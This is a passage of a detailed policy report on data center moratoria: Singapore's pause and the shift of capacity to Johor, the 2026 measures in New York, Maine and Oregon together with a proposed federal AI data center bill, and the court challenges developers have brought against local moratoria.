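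The minister cited the rapid growth of data centers. In the previous five years, the government had approved 14 data centers on industrial State land, with a combined 768 MW for computing equipment, up from 12 with 307 MW in the five years before that. Data centers use a lot of water and electricity, and Singapore has little land and few sources of renewable power.

Projects approved before the pause went ahead. Three data centers that rent space to many customers opened in Singapore in 2021, and Google's third data center there opened in August 2022, according to JLL, a property consultancy. Singapore had about 1,000 MW of capacity in 2021, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), and 1,072 MW in operation in January 2025. The pause stopped most of the industry's growth but did not shrink it.

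### The conditions for building again

Building resumed through a competition. On July 20, 2022, two government agencies, the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), invited companies to apply for a limited amount of new capacity. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) lists what applicants had to offer:

- a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning that the whole site uses no more than 1.3 units of energy for every unit that reaches the computers
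- the top rating, Platinum, under Singapore's green certification for data centers
- efficient computing equipment and a plan for cutting carbon emissions
- investment or other business that would benefit Singapore's economy

Applicants could also explain how they would strengthen Singapore's international network connections. Early plans for the competition called for at most three winners with 10 to 30 MW each (Global Compliance News, *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres*, 2022). The agencies received more than 20 proposals and in July 2023 chose four, totalling about 80 MW, from Microsoft, Equinix, GDS and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance (EDB, *Four data centre proposals selected*, 2023).

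In 2024 the government published a plan to add 300 MW more. It opened a second competition in December 2025, again received more than 20 proposals, and in August 2026 provisionally awarded 50 MW each to four companies. The terms were stricter this time, and according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026), winners must draw at least half of their power from green sources and build on Jurong Island, where the state is developing a data center park. The agencies will consider whether to hold another round in 18 to 24 months.

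In the four years after the pause ended, Singapore awarded about 280 MW through these competitions, compared with 768 MW approved in the five years before the pause. The pause led to permanent rationing, and companies that lost the competitions still cannot, in practice, build there.

### How much of Johor's growth came from Singapore?

Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometer causeway from Singapore, had about 10 MW of data centers running around 2020, according to *Can the data centre goldrush go green?* by the law firm Mallesons. Its operating capacity grew by an average of 145% a year from 2019 to 2024, according to *What is propelling Malaysia's data centre boom?* by White & Case, another law firm. The first row of figures for Johor below comes from *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025), a presentation by the market research firm DC Byte, and the latest comes from BusinessToday's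 *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

| Place and date | Operating (MW) | Under construction (MW) | Committed, early-stage or planned (MW) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, January 2025 | 1,072 | 22 | 423 | DC Byte |
| Johor, January 2025 | 397 | 206 | 3,178 | DC Byte |
| Johor, July 2025 | 487 | 324 | about 4,800 | BeBeez |
| Johor, first half of 2026 | 1,110 | 602 | 2,486 | BusinessToday |

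The last row uses a different consultancy's count, so differences in definitions may explain some of the jump from 487 to 1,110 MW. Even so, Johor probably now operates about as much capacity as Singapore. The last column is much less reliable, because in January 2025, 61% of Johor's supposed total consisted of early-stage projects that had not yet secured everything they needed, such as land and power.

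Johor is the usual example of leakage. Reuters called it the overwhelming beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium, with $35 billion of investment, in a story Gulf Times published as *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) describes a rapid migration to Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

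At its earlier pace, Singapore would have approved roughly 460 MW during its three-year pause. If the pause had caused all of Johor's building, leakage would be 86% based on Johor's 397 MW in January 2025 and about 240% based on its 1,110 MW in 2026. The pause cannot plausibly have caused more than twice as much building as it prevented, so most of the recent growth must have other causes.

BeBeez describes several reasons for the growth of data centers in Johor. Demand for AI computing took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after Singapore reopened data center applications. Malaysia introduced tax breaks for data centers in 2022, and in 2023 its electricity utility began connecting them in about 12 months instead of three or four years. Johor has 26 times as much land as Singapore and cheaper power and water. Many of its data centers exceed 100 MW, twice the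 size of any that Singapore approved in 2026. Some of the demand that Singapore turned away during the pause went to the area around Kuala Lumpur, not to Johor.

Singapore's pause probably brought companies to Johor earlier than they would otherwise have come, and its rationing keeps sending them there. Both effects would be hard to measure, and nobody seems to have tried with the methods economists used for China's mining ban.

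### Reactors, buildings, chips and computing

China's miners moved in months, and Singapore's data center developers took years. The difference comes mainly from what each had to move.

Companies don't move nuclear reactors, and a company that lost a site also lost most of its years of planning. After California's Sundesert project was cancelled, only investment moved out of state, to the Palo Verde plant in Arizona.

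A finished data center also stays where it is, because much of its cost is in cooling systems, power equipment and fiber-optic lines. George and colleagues judge data centers less mobile than mining farms in the short term but more mobile than traditional heavy industry. Moratoria on new construction apply to planned data centers, which are much easier to move. A developer who relocates before building loses the money spent on land options and permits, and then has to wait for power at the new site. The wait for power is usually the longest part of the move, which is why Malaysia's 12-month connections mattered.

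Mining machines are easy to move because many operators keep them in shipping containers. Most of the machines contain chips that can only mine Bitcoin or a few similar currencies, so an owner who cannot run them in one country must move, sell or scrap them.

The graphics processing units (GPUs) used for AI are as easy to ship as mining machines, though U.S. export rules limit where they may go. They also have many uses, so a rule that stops one use can shift them to another without moving them. When Ethereum abandoned proof-of-work, GPUs could no longer mine it, and George and colleagues found that the hash rates of other currencies immediately jumped by an amount equal to about 30% of Ethereum's. That figure is rough, since a guess in one currency's puzzle isn't equivalent to a guess in another's. It falls to about 22% without Litecoin and Dogecoin, which miners mostly mine with specialized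 machines.

Computing moves most easily, because a customer can rent it over a network from a data center anywhere. Distance adds a short delay, which matters to a bank or trading firm but hardly matters for training an AI model. Customers can also carry their data to the computers. According to BeBeez, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models on American chips there. Singapore has accepted the movement of computing abroad as policy. When the EDB explained its 2023 awards, it praised the winners for linking their Singapore sites with data centers in other countries.

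A halt to data centers in one state is therefore likely to push activity elsewhere more slowly than China's mining ban did, but a larger share of it may eventually move. Some of China's miners had old machines that were worth running only on very cheap power. AI developers want more capacity than they can get, and if a building is blocked, the chips intended for it can go to the next one that has electricity. The main limit on this movement is then how much power and water other places have left, and how much more construction their residents will tolerate.

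### Evidence from 2026

Johor is beginning to reach those limits. In late 2025 the state banned the two most water-intensive categories of data center, which can need as much as 50 million liters a day. In November 2026 its chief minister said the state had approved 21 million of the 73 million liters of treated water a day that data centers had requested, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). A committee that vets new projects had earlier rejected 30% of applications.

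Property consultants expect some of this demand to move again. Nicholas Tuan of Savills told Reuters that he was already seeing more inquiries about Thailand. The credit rating agency Fitch expects much of the demand that Singapore turned away in August 2026 to shift to Johor, BusinessToday reported. Tuan's impression and Fitch's forecast are not counts of projects that left one place and opened in another.

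The closest thing to a measurement is JLL's estimate, reported by Gulf Times, that 57% of data center projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025. JLL lists residents' objections among the causes, along with grid connections and equipment shortages, but did not estimate how much of the delay those objections caused.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no measured shift in response to the U.S. moratoria. New York's order was less than five months old and exempted applications that were already complete, and a large data center takes years to plan and build. Announcements will come sooner than measurements, but they will be easy to misread because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project and then build at whichever site is ready first. A company that drops a New York site and announces one in Ohio may have been planning both. Good evidence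 of leakage would be a project that applied for a New York permit, withdrew because of the order, and then used power elsewhere that no other data center would have used.

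## What do the data center moratoria of 2026 prohibit?

As written, the 2026 data center moratoria could stop less than the word "moratorium" suggests. By early December 2026, governors had paused some state approvals for data centers in New York and Oregon, but no statewide moratorium passed by a legislature appeared to have become law. Maine's governor vetoed the one passed there, and Governor Hochul had not signed New York's.

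### Maine's LD 307

Maine's bill would have blocked more approvals than either governor's pause. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred every state agency, town and quasi-independent state body from issuing any approval for "the development, construction or operation" of a data center with a load of 20 MW or more before November 1, 2027. It would also have barred them from accepting applications, whereas California's Energy Commission must still accept applications for reactors.

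The bill defined a data center as any facility that mainly houses equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, and that uses cooling or similar controls to keep the equipment working. It did not mention AI. It contained no exemptions, so a project with only some of its permits would have had to wait.

LD 307 also created a council of officials, utilities, and environmental, labor and tribal representatives. The council was to work out how to protect electricity customers and the grid, limit environmental harm, and still allow "responsible and appropriately sited economic development". It had $95,000 for outside help, and its report was due by February 1, 2027, nine months before the freeze ended, which would have left legislators time to write permanent rules.

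The House passed the bill by 79 votes to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13, according to the Sun Journal. Neither margin reached the two thirds needed to override a veto, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. In her veto message, she called a moratorium "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to electricity rates and the environment in other states (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). She wanted an exemption for a $550 million data center project in Jay, at the former Androscoggin Mill, which closed in 2023. The town had worked on the project for two years. The project was under contract, had several permits, and would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. Mills expected it to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

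The bill might also have limited a project at the former Loring Air Force Base. The developer had arranged for 24 MW of power in addition to the 2 MW already in the building, according to The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. The developer could still have built a 19 MW version, because the bill did not restrict anything smaller than 20 MW.

### New York's Executive Order 62

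Executive Order 62, which Hochul signed on July 14, 2026, covers data centers that use or can use 50 MW or more. According to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), buildings on the same or adjoining sites count together. A developer therefore cannot avoid the order by splitting one campus into several 40 MW buildings, but could build below 50 MW in total. Davis Polk suggests that clients with early-stage projects consider doing so.

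Under the order, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a covered data center. DEC can still grant approvals that involve no judgment, such as registrations or coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges. A data center that can be designed to need only these approvals has, in Davis Polk's words, "a clear path forward".

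Local approvals continue, so the planning board in Massena can finish the review of the 635 MW project that was under way in June. The order also does not freeze requests to connect to the grid. New York's grid operator had nearly 12,000 MW of data center requests waiting in May 2026, about eleven times the output of one Diablo Canyon reactor, though many of those projects will never be built.

The research sites that the order exempts include Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for AI research at New York universities. It would be odd for the state to exempt an AI computing project of its own if its aim were to slow AI.

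While permits are on hold, the Department of Public Service must prepare a generic environmental impact statement on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. It must also take public comments and hold a hearing. The order requires the department to consider making data centers contribute upfront to the cost of grid improvements, cut their electricity use when power is short, and pay into an insurance pool. The pool would protect other customers from paying for equipment built for a data center that later closes or never opens.

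New York's freeze ends when the Department of Public Service submits its final impact statement, whatever the findings, but law firms have disagreed about whether it must do so within a year. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, write that the department must submit the statement within 12 months, but they also call the one-year figure a target. Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) says the order does not limit the freeze to a year. The confusion may come from a separate report on water withdrawals, which the Department of Environmental Conservation must finish within 12 months.

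### The act Hochul had not signed

On June 4, almost six weeks before the order, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642 in the Senate, A11560 in the Assembly). Some outlets reported in July that Hochul had signed the act, but she had signed the order instead. Her office said the act was complex and needed more work, according to Kosek and Lee. *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026), an article by the local news site FingerLakes1, reported that the Assembly bill's official record still listed it as passed but not signed on November 10. State senator Kristen Gonzalez was urging Hochul to sign the act and argued that the November elections had strengthened the case for it. Dalban reported that it had still not reached the governor's desk on December 2. New York governors often sign a bill after legislators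 agree to amend it early the next year, so the act's terms may change even if Hochul approves it.

The act's freeze covers data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, DEC could not issue them any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" for one year. The freeze would include the routine approvals that the order does not restrict.

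In other ways the act is looser than the order. It exempts any data center whose construction began by the day the act took effect. The order has no such exemption, and its coverage depends on whether DEC had declared an application complete. The act also lets DEC modify permits it has already issued, which could allow some existing data centers to expand, while the order covers expansions. Another law firm summary, DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), says both measures exempt manufacturing, research, education and medical care, but the Senate text exempts only research facilities that a public research institution controls.

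Most of the act would remain in force after the pause ends. Before DEC could approve a data center of 20 MW or more, the developer would have to hold a public hearing in a host community and tell residents the project's expected energy and water use and its tax incentives. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class that pays the full cost of serving it. Every data center with a peak load of at least 5 MW would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. Builders would have to pay union-level wages and use American steel. These requirements would probably affect New York's data centers more than the one-year pause would, particularly since large projects take years to plan.

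### What New York changed after the mining moratorium

All three measures follow New York's 2022 mining moratorium in pairing a temporary halt with a study. They differ mainly in which projects they cover, how they treat applications already filed, and whether the study is due before the halt ends.

| Measure | Covers | Projects already under way | Halt ends | Study due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York mining law, 2022 | Carbon-fueled plants powering miners behind the meter | Exempt if the application came before the law | After two years | After one year |
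| Maine LD 307 (vetoed) | Data centers of 20 MW or more | No exemption | November 1, 2027 | February 1, 2027 |
| New York act (unsigned in early December 2026) | Data centers of 20 MW or more | Exempt if construction has begun | After one year | Within 18 months |
| New York order, 2026 | Data centers of 50 MW or more | Exempt if DEC had declared the application complete | When the study is final | No deadline |

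The most useful change is that the 2026 measures use megawatts to determine which data centers they cover, so they include those that run on grid power, which the mining law did not do for miners. The change is incomplete in New York, where the order still stops only projects that need a discretionary DEC permit.

The order also addresses the gap that let Greenidge continue by putting applications filed before July 14 on hold unless DEC had already declared them complete. According to Kosek and Lee, DEC may refuse to declare an application complete until the applicant states in writing whether it concerns a data center.

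Hochul's order ties the end of the halt to the end of the study, much as Assemblywoman Kelles proposed in 2025 for a revived mining moratorium. The order assigns the study to the Department of Public Service instead of DEC, and Kosek and Lee report that the department will use an already open proceeding on grid connections. That may save some time, but if the department worked as slowly as DEC did on mining, even its draft would not be published until early 2029.

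The act repeats the mining law's weakness because its freeze would end six months before its study was due. The study is due no later than 18 months after enactment, although the Rockefeller Institute of Government described it as due no sooner than that. DEC could therefore finish early, but to give legislators the findings before the freeze ended, it would need to publish a draft, take comments for at least 120 days, and hold hearings in five regions within a year of enactment.

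### Oregon's two pauses

Governor Tina Kotek created Oregon's moratorium in two steps, using powers she already had. On September 8 she told every state agency to stop work on unapproved requests to lease, buy, cross or otherwise use state-owned property for data centers. The pause lasts until July 1, 2027, unless the governor or the legislature decides otherwise (Oregon Governor's Office, *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*). "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she told a rally that day, adding that legislators needed to act in 2027 (KLCC, *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium*, 2026).

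On October 9, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek wrote to Leah Feldon, director of the state's Department of Environmental Quality, telling the department to pause new air and water pollution permits for data centers until the following July. The pause covers expansions as well as new sites, and it includes federal permits that the state issues, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the industry criticized the pause. Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit, had asked for a three-year pause. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* called the letter a request, while The Corvallis Advocate called it an order, a difference that matters little as long as the department complies.

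Like Hochul's order, the October pause works through environmental permits, so a data center that needs no new air or water permit and no state land could still go ahead. But most large data centers have backup diesel generators, which usually need an air permit, so the pause is probably broader than it looks.

### Virginia, other states and tax breaks

Virginia has more data centers than any other place in the world. Legislators there defeated a 2026 bill that would have halted approvals until the grid cleared its backlog, according to a May survey by the law firm McGuireWoods, *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026). In October a state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, DCD reported. The legislature meets again in January 2027. Virginia does not allow local moratoria, so only a state law could impose one.

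Most of the other state bills have also failed or stalled. By May, these included bills in Georgia, Oklahoma, South Dakota, New Hampshire and Maryland, according to McGuireWoods. A Minnesota bill would freeze permits until a year after the state's utility commission reported, as Kelles wanted for mining, but it had not received a hearing. A Pennsylvania bill would pause "high impact" data centers of 25 MW or more for three years and let municipalities prohibit them.

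Some states have paused tax breaks instead, so developers can still build at their own expense. Oregon's HB 4084 suspended for one year the property tax breaks for new data centers in its enterprise zones, where the state encourages investment. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker told his commerce department to stop processing new tax-incentive agreements for data centers from July 1, according to Particle.news' *New York and Illinois Move to Pause New Large Data Centers*.

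### Towns and counties

Local moratoria work through land-use approvals, which New York's order does not restrict. In May the town of Lysander, near Syracuse, unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium after more than 350 residents came to oppose a 300 MW data center on 120 acres, according to the Rockefeller Institute. St. Lawrence County, where the Massena project would go, did not adopt a moratorium but urged its towns to consider one. In November the town of Lansing, in the Finger Lakes, was moving toward an outright ban, and the mining company TeraWulf, which wants to build there, had taken the town to court over records.

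Hillsboro, Oregon, stopped accepting new land-use applications for data centers on July 27. It was the first city in the state to do so, according to OPB (2026). The moratorium was set to last 120 days, until late November, unless the city extended it.

Counts of local moratoria vary with what they include. Bommarito's April total of at least 222 includes energy projects, so it overstates the number aimed at data centers. In July, Linklaters (2026) counted more than 100 adopted data center moratoria nationwide. Jones Day said only that more than 100 municipalities had "adopted or considered" one that same month. The difference is large enough that anyone citing a count should state whether it includes proposals. Running totals also soon include expired moratoria, because many last only six months or a year.

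### The federal bill

The federal Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Congress had not passed by early December, is the only one of these measures that defines its coverage mainly by AI. It covers sites that do AI work "at scale", as well as any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or can supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Ordinary server racks typically draw less than 10 kilowatts, while a rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100, so the hardware criteria would cover nearly every large site built for advanced AI. They would probably also cover some scientific supercomputers.

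The bill would also freeze upgrades to existing data centers. If that includes replacing old chips with faster ones, it would close the largest gap in the state measures, which let an operator multiply the computing it does in the same building on the same power. The Secretary of Energy would have to decide what counts as an upgrade and what counts as AI work "at scale".

To keep the work from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware, including AI chips, to countries that lack comparable protections. No state could do this, since the federal government controls exports. Companies in those countries could still use chips they already have or buy them elsewhere, but the ban directly addresses the movement of work to other places, which none of the state measures attempts.

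The freeze could not end until Congress passed laws requiring federal review of AI products before release and protecting consumers from higher electricity bills. The laws would also have to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share AI's economic gains, limit the environmental damage from data centers, and require union labor to build them.

### Which measures are about AI?

The state measures concern electricity bills, water and land. Maine's council had to consider load growth, rates, water and emissions. New York's act requires a study that also covers farmland and electronic waste. Kotek's office said her September pause was meant to keep water, power and infrastructure costs from falling on Oregonians. None of these measures requires anyone to study what the computers are used for. A data center that streams films and one that trains a frontier AI model face the same rules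 if they need the same permits and draw the same power.

Vermont's S.205 comes closest to an exception among the states because it would pause "AI data centers" above 100 MW until July 2030. But the bill pairs the pause with an impact study and had not left a Senate committee by May.

A state legislator might still support one of these bills out of fear of AI, but the bill's wording affects how well it addresses that fear. New York's order could end while AI was becoming more dangerous, whereas the federal bill's freeze would continue until Congress had also dealt with AI itself. That makes the federal bill much more relevant to anyone who wants to slow AI, but also much harder to pass.

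## Which court challenges threaten data center moratoria?

Developers have beaten several local data center moratoria, mostly on narrow grounds. One county lacked evidence for a finding that state law required, and another tried to halt a project after giving it a zoning permit. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held that governments can never pause data centers, and nobody appears to have sued over New York's statewide order. In *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*, written soon after Hochul signed the order, the law firm Thompson Hine considered challenges likely.

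The table shows how far each dispute had gone by then. A complaint is only one side's account, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

| Place | What is in dispute | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | Emergency moratorium | Trial court struck it down in September; the county is writing another |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | One-year moratorium | Trial judge exempted the developer |
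| Hill County, Texas | Moratorium | County repealed it and the developer dropped the suit; no ruling |
| Nashville, federal court | Moratorium and new zoning rules | Judge refused an injunction and dismissed claims in October, but the developer may refile |
| Nashville, zoning board | Whether the old rules apply | Board ruled against the developer on December 3; it may appeal |
| Nashville, a different developer | Four-year hold on a non-data-center project | Appeals court revived the suit in August; no ruling on the merits |
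| Trenton, Ohio | Voter-approved ban above 25 MW | Complaint only |
| Gibraltar, Michigan | One-year moratorium | Complaint only |
| Andover Township, New Jersey | Ban | Complaint only |
| British Columbia, Canada | Freeze on grid connections for crypto miners | Province won at trial and on appeal |

### Did the right body act?

A state legislature holds the police power, but counties, towns and governors have only the powers that a constitution or statute gives them. Bommarito estimates that about 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which judges resolve any doubt about a local power against the locality. In home rule states, a local government may generally act unless the state has forbidden it.

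In the leading case on local moratoria, *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne* (1975), Virginia's highest court voided the county's emergency freeze on development plans because the zoning statutes gave the county "no express or implied" power to adopt one. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not impose a moratorium either and instead required each new data center to apply for a special exception.

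Legal objections ended moratoria in two counties before a judge ruled on either. Hill County, Texas, adopted one even though Texas counties generally cannot zone, and a developer, RCM Hill, sued for $100 million. The commissioners repealed the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the company later dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a survey by the law firm WilmerHale. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, which let a $5 billion project by the crypto mining company Hut 8 move forward again (Olsen 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

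Imperial County had the power to impose a moratorium but did not justify it adequately. California lets a city or county adopt an emergency zoning freeze without the usual notice and hearings if it finds a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The developer of what would be the state's largest data center argued that residents' opposition was not such a threat, and the court agreed that the county had not provided enough evidence, according to Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*. The county is drafting a new moratorium to meet the court's objections, and the project still needs an environmental review, so the developer has gained time at most. Other moratoria may have the same weakness, since only about one in five of the texts Bommarito analyzed contain detailed findings.

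A governor's moratorium can be challenged for going further than the legislature authorized. For that reason, New York's highest court struck down a governor's order requiring state employees to disclose their finances in *Rapp v. Carey* (1978). Hochul's order is easier to defend, because it instructs a department she supervises about applications already within its authority. But the state's Environmental Conservation Law sets deadlines for that department. It has 15 days to decide whether an application is complete, and usually 45 or 90 days to rule on a complete one if there is no hearing. If it misses the second deadline, the applicant can demand a decision and, in many cases, receives the permit by default if none comes within five working days.

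A developer could argue that a governor cannot suspend deadlines set by statute, though none appears to have done so in court. The state would probably answer that an application is not complete until its environmental review is far enough along, and that the statewide study is part of that review. The state could also cite the legislature's data center act as evidence that lawmakers wanted a pause, while a developer could cite it as evidence that they thought a pause needed a statute and chose terms different from the governor's. Hochul could remove most of the doubt by signing the act.

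### Vested rights

States disagree about when a developer gains a vested right to finish a project under the old rules. California's Supreme Court set a strict test in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), where a company that had spent more than $2 million on its site lost because it had no building permit. Ohio's Supreme Court was much more generous in *Gibson v. City of Oberlin* (1960), holding that an owner whose application complies with the zoning in force has a right to the permit, even if the city changes the rules before issuing it.

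The largest pending vested rights dispute over data centers is in Ohio. On November 3, 2026, about 80% of voters in Trenton approved a charter amendment banning data centers that draw more than 25 MW. Prologis, a real estate company, was already building a 250 MW data center there. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that Prologis sued in federal court on November 12. The company says the city began approving its plans in September 2025, issued a zoning certificate that December, and kept issuing permits while Prologis spent more than $42 million. Trenton's measure is a permanent ban, but the same vested rights argument would apply to a moratorium.

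If those facts hold up, Prologis has a strong case under Ohio law. Its weak point is that a resident challenged the site plan in April 2026, so opponents can argue that the company spent money after that date at its own risk. But the city rejected the challenge in June. *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reported that construction was continuing in mid-November.

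The residents also doubt that the city will defend the ban wholeheartedly, because it approved the project. On November 19 they asked to join the case, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*). The same doubt could arise wherever voters halt a project that officials wanted.

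In North Carolina, ECO TIP West had spent $11 million on a 750 MW project to serve crypto miners when Chatham County adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026. The company relied on a county zoning permit confirming that the law allowed the use. A state judge exempted the company from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Officials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided a similar dispute by reviewing a data center application under the zoning that applied when the developer filed it.

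Nashville's zoning board reached the opposite conclusion. DC BLOX applied to build two data centers next to the city's zoo before the Metro Council adopted stricter rules in July 2026. The city's zoning administrator, Joey Hargis, decided that the old rules still applied, and the zoo and a councilmember appealed. Bill Herbert, a former zoning administrator representing the zoo, argued that state law requires an issued building permit, which DC BLOX lacked, and that the city had rejected its site plan in June. The company's lawyer replied that DC BLOX claimed a vested right in the use of the land, not in a permit.

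On December 3 the board sided with the zoo, although the board's chair called the state law "weirdly written", according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026). DC BLOX can appeal to the county's chancery court but had not decided whether to do so. The company can still apply again under the new rules.

Few developers held up by New York's order could win a vested rights claim, because New York requires a valid permit as well as substantial building and spending, and the order mainly holds up projects that still lack a state permit. Elsewhere, vested rights weaken a moratorium one project at a time. A court that recognizes a vested right exempts only that project, so the projects closest to completion are the ones exempted.

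### Due process and equal treatment

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking property without due process and from denying anyone equal protection. Judges rarely use either clause to overturn land-use rules. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the Supreme Court held that if a zoning decision is "fairly debatable", the legislature's judgment stands. A challenger must show that the rule is arbitrary and has no substantial relation to public welfare. Bommarito concludes that a moratorium with a legitimate planning purpose passes this test almost by definition.

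On July 21, Nashville adopted a moratorium on data center permits that would run until December 1. DC BLOX sued in federal court on August 11, arguing that the city had rushed the moratorium through after news of the company's project came out, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). The company alleged violations of due process and equal protection and said the city had treated another pending data center application differently, Techstrong IT reported.

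In October the judge refused to block the moratorium and found the complaint inconsistent about what kind of property right the company was asserting, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. A due process claim fails without such a right, and the company had faced a closely related problem at the zoning board. Accounts of the ruling differ. Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* reported that the court had largely dismissed the suit, while Byrom's *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge* (2026) counted three dismissed claims out of nine, with 21 days to refile them. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company may try again.

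Nashville's moratorium then ended on schedule, with another federal hearing due the same week, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). A city that needs only a few months may be able to finish its new rules before a judge considers the merits of a challenge, and the dispute then shifts to those rules.

In the Gibraltar suit, the developers Raeden and Cal Realty claim that the city's moratorium unfairly singles out their application to build a 100 MW data center on the site of a former steel mill near Detroit (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). The Supreme Court allowed unequal-treatment claims by a single landowner in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), but the owner must show that the government treated similar people better without a rational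 reason.

Unequal treatment is hard to show when a town has received only one data center proposal. Towns often adopt a moratorium in response to the first large project, and it then applies to later ones too. DC BLOX would have a stronger claim if Nashville did let a comparable application proceed. Allnutt cites a legal expert who said that moratoria usually survive in court and that the suit against Gibraltar may be a way to get the city to negotiate. Michigan also gives cities such as Gibraltar broad home rule powers that townships lack.

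In New Jersey, National Land Developers calls Andover Township's ban arbitrary because officials had planned to allow a data center only months earlier, before residents protested angrily. *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) reports that more than 25 towns in the state had banned data centers by August 2026 and that only two of them had faced lawsuits. A reversal under public pressure looks bad for the township in a complaint, but it is ordinary for elected officials to change course after hearing from voters.

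### Is a moratorium a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A rule can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation removing all economic use of land is almost always a taking. For lesser burdens, judges weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action under *Penn Central* (1978).

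*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) settled how takings law applies to moratoria. The agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, from 1981 to 1984, while it wrote a regional plan. The owners argued that because they had temporarily lost all use of their land, the agency automatically owed them compensation. The Court rejected this argument 6–3. Justice Stevens wrote that judges must consider the whole property over its whole life, not just the 32 months. He reasoned that an automatic rule would make ordinary planning delays too expensive and push officials to write rules in a hurry. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, compared a ban on building that lasts for years to a government lease of the land.

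The decision left 32-month moratoria open to challenge. The owners had chosen to rely on the automatic rule, so the justices did not decide whether the owners would have won under *Penn Central*. Stevens also wrote that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

Data center moratoria are easier to defend than Tahoe's moratorium because an owner can still build a warehouse or a factory on the same land. New York's order is more vulnerable to challenge because it has no fixed end date. If the state's study runs years late, as its crypto mining study has, a developer whose land is suited only to a data center would have a much stronger claim.

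A recent ruling helps developers get such claims heard. SW Nashville owns an empty lot in Nashville's East Bank district and applied for a building permit that complied with all zoning rules. As Judge Hermandorfer described in *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville*, the city has kept a hold on the property since mid-2022 instead of processing the application normally. A trial judge dismissed the company's suit as premature. On August 14, 2026, the federal Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the takings and due process claims were ripe, or ready to be heard, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). It did not decide whether the city owes the company anything. The case does not involve data centers, but the Sixth Circuit covers Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, where the Gibraltar, Trenton and DC BLOX suits are pending.

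A developer who wins a takings claim usually gets money, and the moratorium can continue. One large judgment might be enough to make a town end its moratorium, but a state could afford to pay a few.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and judges have long inferred that states may not discriminate against it. A state that favors its own businesses over outsiders nearly always loses. If a law treats both alike, a challenger must show that its burden on interstate commerce far outweighs its benefit to the state.

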